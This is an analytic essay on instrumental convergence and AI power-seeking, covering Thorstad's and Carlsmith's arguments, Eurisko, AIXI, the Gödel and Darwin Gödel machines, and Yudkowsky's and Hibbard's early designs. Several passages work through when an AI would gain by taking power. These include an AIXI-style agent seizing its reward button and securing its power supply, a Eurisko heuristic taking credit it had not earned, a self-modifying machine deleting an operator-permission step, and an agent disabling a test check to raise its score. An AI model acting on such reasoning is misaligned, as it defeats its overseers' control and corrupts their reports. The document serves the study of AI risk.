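*On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that single-mindedness is a carefully argued conclusion and not a hidden assumption, because an agent with many goals can behave as if it had only one. Suppose that an agent cares about parks and paperclips. If it gives *x* units of land to parks and *y* units to paperclip factories, its utility is

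U = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − 1/(1 + y))

Each part rises from 0 towards 1, but the part for parks approaches 1 much sooner. With 100 units of land, the agent's best choice is to give about 9 to parks and 91 to factories. With a million units, it gives about 28 to parks and the rest to factories, so an observer would see a world made almost entirely of paperclip factories.

The example supports the reply, but it also shows that an agent's secondary goals can survive. With 9 units of land, the agent's goal for parks is already more than 99.9% satisfied, and parks get more land as the agent grows richer. Whether people would be happy with this depends on whether 28 units are enough for them, not just for the utility function. Having many goals would not make the agent any safer if none of them included anything that people need.

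*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) rejects Amodei's optimism more completely. It predicts that, unless someone invents new techniques, a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it. It argues that the behaviour of humans and language models so far is no reason to expect otherwise.

Another reply is that even if one company builds a capable system that doesn't seek power, a rival may be able to build a more powerful one that does. Developers are also working to make their systems better at pursuing goals. This argument from competition is probably the best answer to Ngo and Amodei, because it does not require every capable system to be a maximiser. But the prediction now depends on what people will choose to build and whether systems that plan ruthlessly for outcomes perform better, which are both open questions.

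### What else a system might want

Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that a prediction of disaster needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit:

- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

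Most people want to be paid for their work, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad says this is partly because most people don't find the idea of ruling the world very appealing, as well as because they expect to fail.

One common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will deploy misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals that people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that a slightly misaligned system, such as one that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, would hardly be dangerous. To be a threat, a system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that this loss hardly mattered to it.

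Thorstad doubts that the known failures of training will become this severe. For example, researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value keys for their own sake. But the agent was very simple, and any modern language model could explain what was wrong with its behaviour. Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, as happens in a story by Stuart Russell. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

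Carlsmith had already given the main reply to this kind of evidence, which is that a capable AI will probably need to understand what people want, but it is difficult to get it to pursue those things for their own sake. GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew what a decent agent would say, which is weaker evidence about what a more powerful agent would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have good reason to hide them. Still, this reply doesn't show that a well-spoken system is likely to be dangerous, only that it could be.

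Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also too demanding in one respect. It concerns a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* systems seek power, and one might be enough if it were powerful enough. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Supporters would still need a reason to expect at least one such agent, and the mere possibility of dangerous agents isn't one.

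Thorstad doesn't think Turner and his colleagues' theorems provide that reason. The theorems deal mainly with avoiding shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to take over the world. At most, they help explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that was already trying to take over.

Thorstad also builds a dilemma on the fact that the count depends on how designers represent being off. If they replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large enough network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, most goals would favour going there. If Turner's supporters accept this, the danger has an easy solution. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, they can't rely on counting states to show that it would avoid being switched off.

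Thorstad's last objection is to rearranging an agent's values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but if someone swapped the values he gives the two outcomes, his preference would reverse. If blackmail and murder were also possible, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. This doesn't mean that he nearly became one, because genes and upbringing don't set people's values at random.

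Krakovna and Kramar's work answers this only in part, because they still treat all the goals that fit an agent's training as equally likely.

### Comparing power with the alternatives

In February 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too "amorphous" in some of his earlier work. It is not enough to say that an AI has some incentive to seek power. We also have to compare its best plan for taking power with the best thing it could do instead. In a simplified version of his framework, the AI tries to take power if

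p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > N

Here *p* is the probability of success, S is the value of success to the AI, F is the value of failure, C is how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and N is the value of its best alternative.

Suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth 0, the AI's objections to taking power subtract 20 either way, and the best alternative is worth 70. The AI will then try to take power only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the alternative is worth 85, it won't try even if it is certain to succeed, because success would be worth only 80 after subtracting its objections.

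Carlsmith thinks AI systems are likely to plan and to care about outcomes at least a little, and that existing ones already meet many of the conditions for this. He is less sure that they will care about the distant future. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, even if those computers would help. But people also want AI systems to manage pensions and help companies grow over several years.

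Carlsmith finds the argument "much less clear" on whether seeking power would be worthwhile overall, even for a superintelligence. He thinks the traditional argument assumed an AI that could easily take over the world in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the risk of failure and would probably find a route it didn't object to. In the formula, *p* would be close to 1 and C close to 0, so the AI would take power if it preferred the result even slightly to its best alternative.

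Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that an AI could gain such an advantage if progress is very fast. But he thinks people may be able to prevent this, partly because many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help. Relying on those systems is also risky, because they might join forces against people or stop working for them.

If the AI can't be sure of success, people can influence both what it wants and what it is able to do, and neither kind of control has to be perfect. In the first example, an AI with a 95% chance of success would try to take power, because the attempt would be worth 75 and the alternative only 70. Either better security that reduced its chance to 85% or a change in its goals that made the alternative worth 80 would be enough to stop it. But if it were certain to succeed by a route it didn't object to, the attempt would be worth 100, and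 the same change would no longer be enough.

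## Early self-improving designs that maximised reward or proven utility

Computer scientists designed self-improving machines long before Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about instrumental goals. Eurisko, a program from around 1980, rated and rewrote its own rules. AIXI (2000) is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises its reward. The Gödel machine (2003) is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is worthwhile. The designers' proofs about AIXI and the Gödel machine do not address whether the machine's goal is a good one.

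### Eurisko and the rule that took the credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko in 1976. His earlier program AM had discovered mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM eventually stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover heuristics as well.

As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each concept as a list of labelled slots. One slot named the concept's creator, and another gave its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that rose and fell with experience. Heuristics were concepts too, so they could rate, alter and produce other heuristics. At first every creator slot held Lenat's name, but according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, more and more came to hold the names of heuristics.

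Eurisko's best-known success was in a fleet-design contest for *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Over about 1,300 hours of computing time, the program varied the design, simulated battles between the versions and looked for rules that explained why one fleet won. About every twelve hours, Lenat deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked, and he gives himself 60% of the credit for the result. Eurisko's fleet of 96 mostly small, slow and heavily armoured ships won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

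Lenat says that Eurisko found loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people, 100. This is an unforeseen optimum, an outcome that ranks highest under a stated goal but that the goal's designers did not think of. It suited Lenat, who wanted to win, but not the game's designers, who had expected players to build more realistic fleets.

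Lenat's method of assigning credit also had a loophole. H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, soon had a worth close to the maximum, and Lenat could not see why. After watching it, he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

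Eurisko rewarded rules whose names appeared on good discoveries, so a rule like H59 could raise its worth by writing its name there. H59 was not a maximiser, and there is no sign that it planned anything. One guideline for choosing which rules to run was to prefer those with higher worth, other things being equal, so unearned credit could bring a rule more computing time.

Eurisko also once produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, this heuristic was one of the first that it deleted, but nothing in the design guaranteed that. Eurisko kept records of what had worked, but it also relied on Lenat to read its results each morning.

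### AIXI and the sum of future rewards

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) proposed AIXI, an agent meant to act well in any computable environment without knowing in advance which one it was in. AIXI is a standard of ideal behaviour and does not rewrite its own program, but later writers used it to study agents that do.

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent produces an output yₖ, and the environment sends back an input xₖ. Part of this input is an ordinary observation, and part is a number cₖ, which Hutter at first called credit and later called reward. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *m* is the last cycle the agent plans for, it chooses

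yₖ = argmax(yₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(yₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(yₘ) Σ(xₘ) [cₖ + … + cₘ] × ξ(xₖ…xₘ | h, yₖ…yₘ)

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what it ranges over, and "argmax" means the output that gives the highest total. Each "Σ" averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" represents the agent then choosing its best reply. The probability ξ comes from treating the environment as an unknown computer program. Each program that fits the history so far has a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much.

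If the agent knew the true probabilities and used them in place of ξ, no other way of acting would have a higher expected reward. For the realistic case, in which the agent doesn't know them, Hutter offered what he called strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but admitted that this was difficult to prove rigorously. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) claims that AIXI could learn any learnable task, but describes AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm. A computer could get closer and closer to AIXI's choices, but could never verify that it had reached them.

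Hutter therefore designed a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. In every cycle, it runs all programs up to a certain length for a limited time. Each program produces a possible output and an estimate of the reward that would follow. The agent follows the program with the highest estimate among those it has proved never overestimate their reward. Eurisko's heuristic H59, which raised its own rating by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries, would have had trouble passing this test. The design needs an enormous amount of computation because the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length. With a limit of 100 bits, the agent might have to run about 10^30 programs in every cycle.

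Hutter wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans. He had the environment supply the rewards because people would eventually be that environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". This is a plan for how people will use the agent, but the formula does not enforce it, because the sum cₖ + … + cₘ has no term for where the rewards come from. A reward of 1 counts the same whether the operator gives it for good work, gives it after being deceived, or has lost control of the reward button.

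For example, suppose an operator presses a button to give the agent a reward of 1, and the agent's work earns this reward in 80% of cycles. The agent could instead spend five cycles getting control of the button and then press it in every cycle. If it did only this, there would be a 50% chance that people would cut off its power after cycle 40. It could rule this out by spending another ten cycles securing its power supply.

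| Plan | Expected reward with 100 cycles left | Expected reward with 20 cycles left |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the operator | 80 | 16 |
| Take the button only | 65 | 15 |
| Take the button and secure the power supply | 85 | 5 |

With 100 cycles left, the agent does best to take both the button and the power supply, but with 20 left it does best to work. If it could earn the reward 90% of the time by working, it would also do best to work with 100 cycles left, since it would earn 90 instead of the 85 it would get by taking over. With 1,000 cycles left, it would still do better to take over, earning 985 instead of 900. None of these figures depends on what the power supply was for or who else needed it.

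Hutter saw part of this problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), where he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents might get more reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He regards this as a general problem that successful AI will cause, not a fault of AIXI. He also considers an agent that has no people to manipulate and whose rewards serve its survival. It might tamper directly with its reward signal, but he thinks it would probably resist, as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

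The comparison with drugs is not very reassuring, because drugs harm people partly by damaging their judgement, whereas a reward-seeking agent with Ring and Orseau's delusion box would keep its judgement. Hutter's argument works only if tampering would shorten the agent's life enough to reduce its total reward. If the agent could tamper safely, it would have no reason to resist, so it would also have a reason to make tampering safe if it could. According to the LessWrong wiki (2020), Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it as they wished.

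### What changes when the agent is part of the world

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are separate machines, and neither can access the other's working memory. AIXI can therefore predict that its rewards will stop, but it can't represent an event that changes how it makes decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats AIXI as a good model of an agent that stands outside its world, and contrasts it with an imagined agent, Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as everything around her. Any machine people build will be in Emmy's position, so AIXI's formula alone doesn't determine how a physical version would protect itself.

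Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied this question in two 2011 papers. In the first, agents could modify their own code and the environment could read it. Ring and Orseau describe these agents as mortal in a sense, because they could change their code so that they no longer pursued their original utility. In the second, on the delusion box, the environment could also rewrite the code.

They also found that an agent that cares only about survival can become too cautious to learn. Suppose the environment has deleted the agent's program for one step every time it tried a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of the pattern, it will never try the action again, even if doing so would reveal something that could help it survive. It will therefore never find out whether the danger has passed.

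In response, Hibbard proposed in 2012 that utility be calculated from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs. Such an agent gains nothing from false inputs that would make its model worse. It needs an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

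Hibbard's proposal deals with agents that deceive themselves, but not with agents that take other people's resources. A paperclip maximiser with an accurate model of the world would still have a reason to take people's metal.

### The Gödel machine and what it has to prove

The practical version of AIXI searches for proofs using a procedure it can never improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, wanted a machine that could rewrite even that part of itself. He named the design, described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how to construct mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

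The designers supply three things:

- a program for dealing with the world, which need not be very good
- a set of axioms, or statements that the machine takes as true, about its hardware, its starting program, its environment and its utility function *u*
- a proof searcher, which looks for useful changes to any of the machine's software, including the searcher itself.

The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs. It works in phases and gives more time to programs with a higher initial probability. In phase *i*, a program with probability P may run for 2^i × P steps. If P is 1/8, the program may run for one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.

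Each proof concerns a specific replacement for the machine's present software. The machine installs the replacement only if it can prove that

u(switch now) > u(do not switch now)

The right-hand side is the value of continuing to run the present software, which would go on searching for better replacements. Suppose one replacement would yield a utility of 120, but searching a little longer would find another worth 150, after allowing for the delay. The machine can't prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, so it doesn't adopt the first replacement. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any change the machine makes is "globally optimal" in this sense, as long as its axioms are consistent. A proof must also account for all the later changes that the new software might make.

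This guarantee is strong, but Schmidhuber acknowledges gaps in it. The machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove, and in some environments it may never be able to prove that any change is worthwhile. The axioms can also be consistent but false. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine may correctly prove from them that it should make a change that turns out to be disastrous.

The theorem holds for any utility function that the designers can state formally. Suppose one machine's utility function counts paperclips, and another's does the same but subtracts 150 if the machine ruins a farm. Both can make 100 clips with their present software, or 200 after a rewrite that would ruin the farm. The first machine can prove that the rewrite is an improvement because it raises utility from 100 to 200, but the second can't because its utility would fall to 50. Each machine acts optimally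 by its own utility function, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either function.

Schmidhuber's design could include a penalty for harm. His axioms may include the costs of actions, and his example is punishing a robot for bumping into an obstacle. But the designers have to think of the penalty and state it precisely. *2006* (2007), a history of AI, describes the goal of a Gödel machine as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function".

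The machine may even rewrite its utility function and the theorem it has to prove, but "only if their new values are provably better according to the old ones". Schmidhuber uses this rule to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that would give it huge rewards. It would refuse for the same reason Gandhi refuses the murder pill. The rule protects a bad utility function just as well as a good one. If the designers of the paperclip machine later realised they had forgotten about farms, the machine would accept their correction only if it could prove that the change would lead to more paperclips.

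The rule also doesn't protect good habits that the utility function leaves out. Suppose the initial software asks an operator for permission before it uses more electricity. If asking takes time and the utility function rewards only speed, the machine may be able to prove that it should delete the request. Lenat dealt with H59 by adding code that the program could not modify. Schmidhuber's theorem requires all the software to be modifiable, although the hardware still controls a few things, such as the clock.

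### Resources and reward in Schmidhuber's paper

Schmidhuber noticed that his machine might seek more resources. He imagines one with a known lifetime of 100 years and a hard problem to solve. It might prove that it should spend the first ten years building faster computers "by exploiting the physical resources of its environment". If its reward depended only on how much computing it did, and it did none while building, this would be worthwhile if the new computers were more than about 11% faster, since they would have 90 years to do what the old ones could do in 100.

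The reasoning is the same as Omohundro's, and the December 2006 version of the paper predates his argument. But Schmidhuber lists the building project among the useful things his machine could do, and never treats it as a danger to people. The axioms would have to specify that some of those resources belonged to somebody, and the utility function would have to penalise their use for that reason.

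Schmidhuber also describes a case in which the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because it could get the most reward by stimulating its own pleasure centre as fast as possible. He restricts this to "certain uninteresting environments", but Ring and Orseau's work suggests that it could happen in interesting ones too, because a clever agent may find a way to make its environment uninteresting. They note that the Gödel machine's proofs would not stop it from taking control of its inputs. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the expected sum of future reward inputs, so a proof that tampering would increase this sum is the kind of proof the machine searches for.

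### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Proving that a change to a complicated program will be beneficial is extremely difficult, and for years nobody had a practical way to build a Gödel machine, which requires such proofs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this changed when capable agents based on language models arrived. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) dropped the proof requirement and tested each change instead.

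The system keeps an archive of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round it picks some of them as parents, and each parent modifies a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds only those that still work to the archive. Parents need not be the current best agent, because a mediocre one may have excellent descendants.

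The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, an agent improved its score by disabling the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault.

The switch from proofs to tests made the idea practical but lost the Gödel machine's ability to take the future into account, because a test score shows how well an agent does now, not how good its successors will be. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which partly makes up for this by judging an agent by the whole family of agents descended from it. This brings it closer to Schmidhuber's comparison between switching now and waiting, but its estimates still depend on the tests, so a family of agents that is good at a trick will do well if the tests reward that trick.

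The Darwin Gödel Machine could not modify the code that maintained its archive and chose the parents, though its designers suggested allowing this in future. Some other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This gives them more ways to improve, but it leaves less code that they cannot change, and Lenat had to put his safeguard against H59 in code of that kind.

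## Early designs that left a smarter machine to find or learn the right goals

AIXI and the Gödel machine left the choice of goal to the user. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was planning a self-improving AI that would begin without a final goal and find out for itself what was worth doing. In 2001, Hibbard proposed a machine that would learn what makes people happy by watching and listening to them. Both men expected the machine to use its intelligence to work out what its designers could not write down.

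### A machine that starts without a goal

Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay *Staring into the Singularity* on a futurist mailing list when he was 17. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) had used the word "singularity" for the change that would follow once technology produced minds greater than ours. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the essay's opening argument that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once AI systems do the work, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

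The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky called it interim because he did not claim to know what ultimately mattered, and he thought a superintelligence would understand that better than people do.

In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) released a half-finished design called *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which applied the same idea to a machine. One section described "Interim Goal Systems" and another ruled out "Asimov Laws", built-in commands like those that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. Yudkowsky thought that a command with no justification would be a fault in an otherwise rational mind. A few days later, Yudkowsky said that an AI built to be irrational "will become irrational in a way we don't expect". When someone on the list suggested telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, Yudkowsky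 answered that nobody was supposed to "tell" it anything.

In a message to Bostrom in February 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how such a machine could still have a reason to act:

1. Either some goal G has value, or no goal has any.
2. If no goal has value, every choice is equally good, so this possibility can't favour one choice over another.
3. The machine can therefore act as if G has value, without believing that it does and without knowing what G is.

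In the notation used earlier for expected utility, let *q* be the probability that some goal has value and *v* the value of achieving it. Then

EU(a) = q × v × P(G | a) + (1 − q) × 0

The second term is always zero. As long as *v* is positive, the best action is the one that makes G most likely, whether *q* is 99% or 1%.

The cancellation is correct, but the argument requires a positive *v*, and Yudkowsky specifies only that it isn't zero. A machine that can't tell whether G is good or bad would have to find out before it had any reason to bring G about.

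### Why the interim rule selects tools and resources

The machine can't work directly towards G, because it doesn't know what G is, but it can acquire resources and generic tools that would help with almost any G. In Yudkowsky's example, a capable AI will probably have a general rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. The machine can apply this rule to G, so it has a reason to think even though nobody has given it a goal.

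The original design, as Yudkowsky (1999) describes it in *Comparative AI disasters*, went further by basing its preferences about G on how much more useful a superintelligence would be than existing intelligence. Its first task would therefore have been to make itself, or something else, superintelligent. Hal Finney, another member of the list, asked what a self-improving machine was supposed to be getting better *at*. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that a superintelligence is defined by "its capability to remake the world".

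Yudkowsky thus relied on instrumental convergence about nine years before Omohundro's paper. Omohundro saw it as a danger in machines that already had goals, whereas Yudkowsky used it to get a machine without goals to act.

Suppose, for example, that a machine believes exactly one goal has true value. If it acts now on its best guess about which goal that is, it has a 30% chance of achieving it. If it first converts a city into computers and uses them to study the question, it has a 72% chance. A slower plan that leaves the city alone gives it a 60% chance.

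If the machine is sure that human welfare is not the true goal, it takes the city. If it gives human welfare a probability *h*, taking the city becomes less attractive, because it would ruin that goal. The chance of success falls to

0.72 × (1 − h)

This is less than 0.6 only if *h* is greater than one sixth, so a machine would spare the city if it put *h* at one third but not if it put *h* at a tenth. Uncertainty about values gives people some protection only if the machine assigns enough probability to their welfare as a candidate goal, which Yudkowsky's rule did not require.

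### What Yudkowsky foresaw in 1998

*Singularity Analysis*, a companion essay from the same year, asks three questions about the motives of superintelligences. Do they need atoms, or have they all the power they want? Do they value humans? If so, would they upgrade us by force? Yudkowsky (1998) works out what each set of answers would mean:

| They need atoms | They value humans | Result |
|---|---|---|
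| Yes | No | "We're dead" |
| Yes | Yes | People stay human or become superintelligent, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | The machines upgrade people by force, or let them live in a simulated world until they grow up |
| No | No | People probably get all the computing capacity they want, or the machines leave them alone |

The first row is the danger Omohundro and Bostrom later wrote about. Yudkowsky said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, that they changed every month, and that he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

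This did not deter him, because he thought that moral questions were questions of truth and that a more intelligent mind would answer them better. He had earlier said that superintelligences would be ethical, but he now added that he had not known what "ethical" meant, and that "the ultimate good could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms".

Yudkowsky also thought that an arbitrary goal was unlikely to last, because a self-improving system would rebuild its own mind many times. After each change, the system could work out again any goal that had reasons behind it, but it would have no basis for restoring an arbitrary goal that had faded. He gave an 85% chance that rational goals would be certain to win at some level of intelligence, at least in the kinds of AI that people might design.

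This worry is sensible for a machine that rebuilds itself carelessly, but it doesn't apply to a maximiser that copies its utility function before changing anything. A maximiser has good reason to make that copy, the same reason Gandhi has to refuse the pill. The 85% also conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still aim only to make paperclips.

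### Objections from the mailing list

In December 1998, Billy Brown suggested building a powerful tool instead of an independent mind. The tool would have a single goal, stop once it achieved that goal, and be unable to rewrite itself while running. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the features Brown wanted to leave out were too central to useful intelligence. He said that Eurisko, for example, would collapse without its ability to watch and improve itself.

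Yudkowsky also wanted to build AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, to destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of 2010 for a self-improving AI, with 2005 "being preferable", and proposed an open-source project and a whole industry to meet it. If his forecast had been right, waiting for a safer design would have been dangerous. But building AI sooner helps only if the AI is less dangerous than nanotechnology, which the plan assumed.

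In February 1999, Bostrom suggested instead that the designers could give the machine respect for human rights as a fundamental value and still let it think freely about morality. If there was an objective morality, the machine could discover it and change its values once it was intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes. Yudkowsky said he could accept this as the outcome of the debate, but worried that a built-in goal might conflict with the goals the AI worked out for itself and drive it insane.

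Two days later he compared two imaginary machines. One, which he named after Bostrom, has the fixed goal of maximising joy. The other works out that pleasure is probably good and pain probably bad. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", and at first they make the same choices. When they redesign their goal systems, the first may throw out its fixed goal as an artefact of the old design, while the second can rebuild its goal because the reasons for it are spread through everything it knows.

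The second machine looks better in this comparison because its reasons are assumed to be good. If it had learned something false about pleasure, that mistake would also be spread through everything it knew and be just as hard to remove.

In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (1999) pointed out that the first step of the interim argument considers only "some goals have value" and "no goals have value", and leaves out a third possibility, that goals have value *to* someone. Fabulich's own goals were real but had value only to Fabulich.

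Yudkowsky (1999) replied that the section Fabulich was criticising was out of date. He wrote that the machine now assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This avoids the false choice between objective value and none, but it gives up the main reason for trusting the machine. If the correct option is only correct to the AI, there is no reason to expect it to be good for people.

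### Friendliness as a fallback

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had changed part of his view. In a reply to the programmer Samantha Atkins, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that designers could give an AI default goals after all. The AI would still look for an objective morality first, and would use the default goals if there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

The message also discusses the Sysop, a proposed superintelligence that would manage the matter of the solar system much as an operating system manages a computer. Atkins thought that any intelligent system would be liable to rebel if people obstructed its goals. Yudkowsky agreed with the logic, but argued that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to people would remove their interference and not the people themselves, because removing them would be "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal". He concluded that the Sysop would develop nanotechnology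 and make itself independent of human interference.

He therefore expected even a friendly machine to seek technology and freedom from control. The outcome would depend on whether its goal was right, because nobody could correct it once the machine was free.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) develops the fallback into a design, described at nearly book length. The design covers AI systems that make plans in the real world, however intelligent they become, so it rules out safeguards that work only while the AI is weak or believes something false. It also assumes that people can't restrain such a system by force.

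In this design, Friendliness is the AI's only final goal. The AI pursues anything else, including its own survival and computing power, only if it predicts that doing so will serve Friendliness. It treats what the programmers say about Friendliness, including their first description, as evidence of what they were trying to describe, so if they made a typing error or left something out, it has a reason to accept the correction. The paperclip-making Gödel machine, by contrast, would accept a correction only if it led to more paperclips.

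The design discusses a version of Minsky's Riemann machine, Yudkowsky's "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which the AI turns the whole solar system into computers. He classes it as a "subgoal stomp", a failure in which pursuing a subgoal defeats the goal it was supposed to serve. Suppose an AI wants to help people, and a proof would help them by 10 units. The AI could get the proof a year earlier by using the Earth as raw material, but that would harm people by a million units. It will wait the extra year if it still wants the proof as a way to help people, but not if it has come to value the proof for its own sake.

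But this diagnosis applies only to a machine that pursues the proof as a means to a higher goal. If the designers made the proof the machine's final goal, using up the solar system would be an unforeseen optimum rather than a subgoal stomp, and keeping subgoals subordinate to the final goal would not prevent it.

In answer to that version, Yudkowsky wrote that the catastrophe horrifies people because everyone can see that it is unfriendly, and that people make such judgements using something complicated in their own minds. If an AI fully understood that complexity, he suggested, there might be no need to compromise on the design. But a machine could understand human judgements well enough to predict them perfectly and still not act on them. The single final goal was supposed to make it act on them, but this would work only if the designers managed to point that goal at the right thing.

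The design also kept part of the 1998 hope. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong", and would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy. This aim is attractive, but it again relies on the machine's intelligence to correct its makers' mistakes about values.

### Yudkowsky's later account

Yudkowsky described this period in a series of essays in September 2008. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Friendly AI began as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This made it easier for him to doubt his earlier view of morality, because he no longer thought everything depended on it. But it also let him change his mind in small steps, admitting a 10% chance that he was wrong and then 20%, without reconsidering the whole plan. In 2001 he had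 accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he still wanted to start programming as soon as there was enough money.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* says that the original mistake was to treat "right" as meaning "compelling to any mind". A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have no use for even a perfectly sound argument that murder is wrong, unless the argument affected the number of clips.

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he did not fully recognise until late 2002 what his 1997 proposals would have done.

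Messages from the time support most of this later account of his own errors. The reply to Atkins describes default goals as this kind of fallback. But the account is too hard on him when it says that he had treated any progress towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger", because *Singularity Analysis* lists the death of everyone as a possible result. He had noticed the danger in 1998, but he thought that a superintelligence would know best and that nobody could control its goals anyway.

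### Hibbard's machine and the tiny smiling faces

Hibbard's 2001 proposal gave the machine a goal from the start. Fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The designers would then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness and guide their behaviour by those predictions.

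*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) includes Yudkowsky's objection, which he published in 2008 after an exchange with Hibbard that began in 2006. A neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones may also classify a tiny molecular picture of a smiley face as a smile, because the training data included no such pictures. While the AI is weak, the easiest way for it to get smiles is to please people, so the design seems to work. Once the AI can build things molecule by molecule, it can fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces instead.

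Each picture would need far less material than a person. If a picture used a million carbon atoms, the carbon in a 60-kilogram person would be enough for about 5 × 10^20 pictures.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was contradicting himself by describing an AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny picture from a human face. In a passage quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard said that his machines would recognise expressions more accurately than people do, and that Yudkowsky should not assume "such a poor implementation" of his idea.

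He was right that a better recogniser would reject the pictures. But the AI can become more intelligent without the recogniser becoming more accurate. If the designers freeze the recogniser early, the AI may later become able to tell the pictures from people while its reward stays the same. It would then keep making the pictures even though it knew they weren't people.

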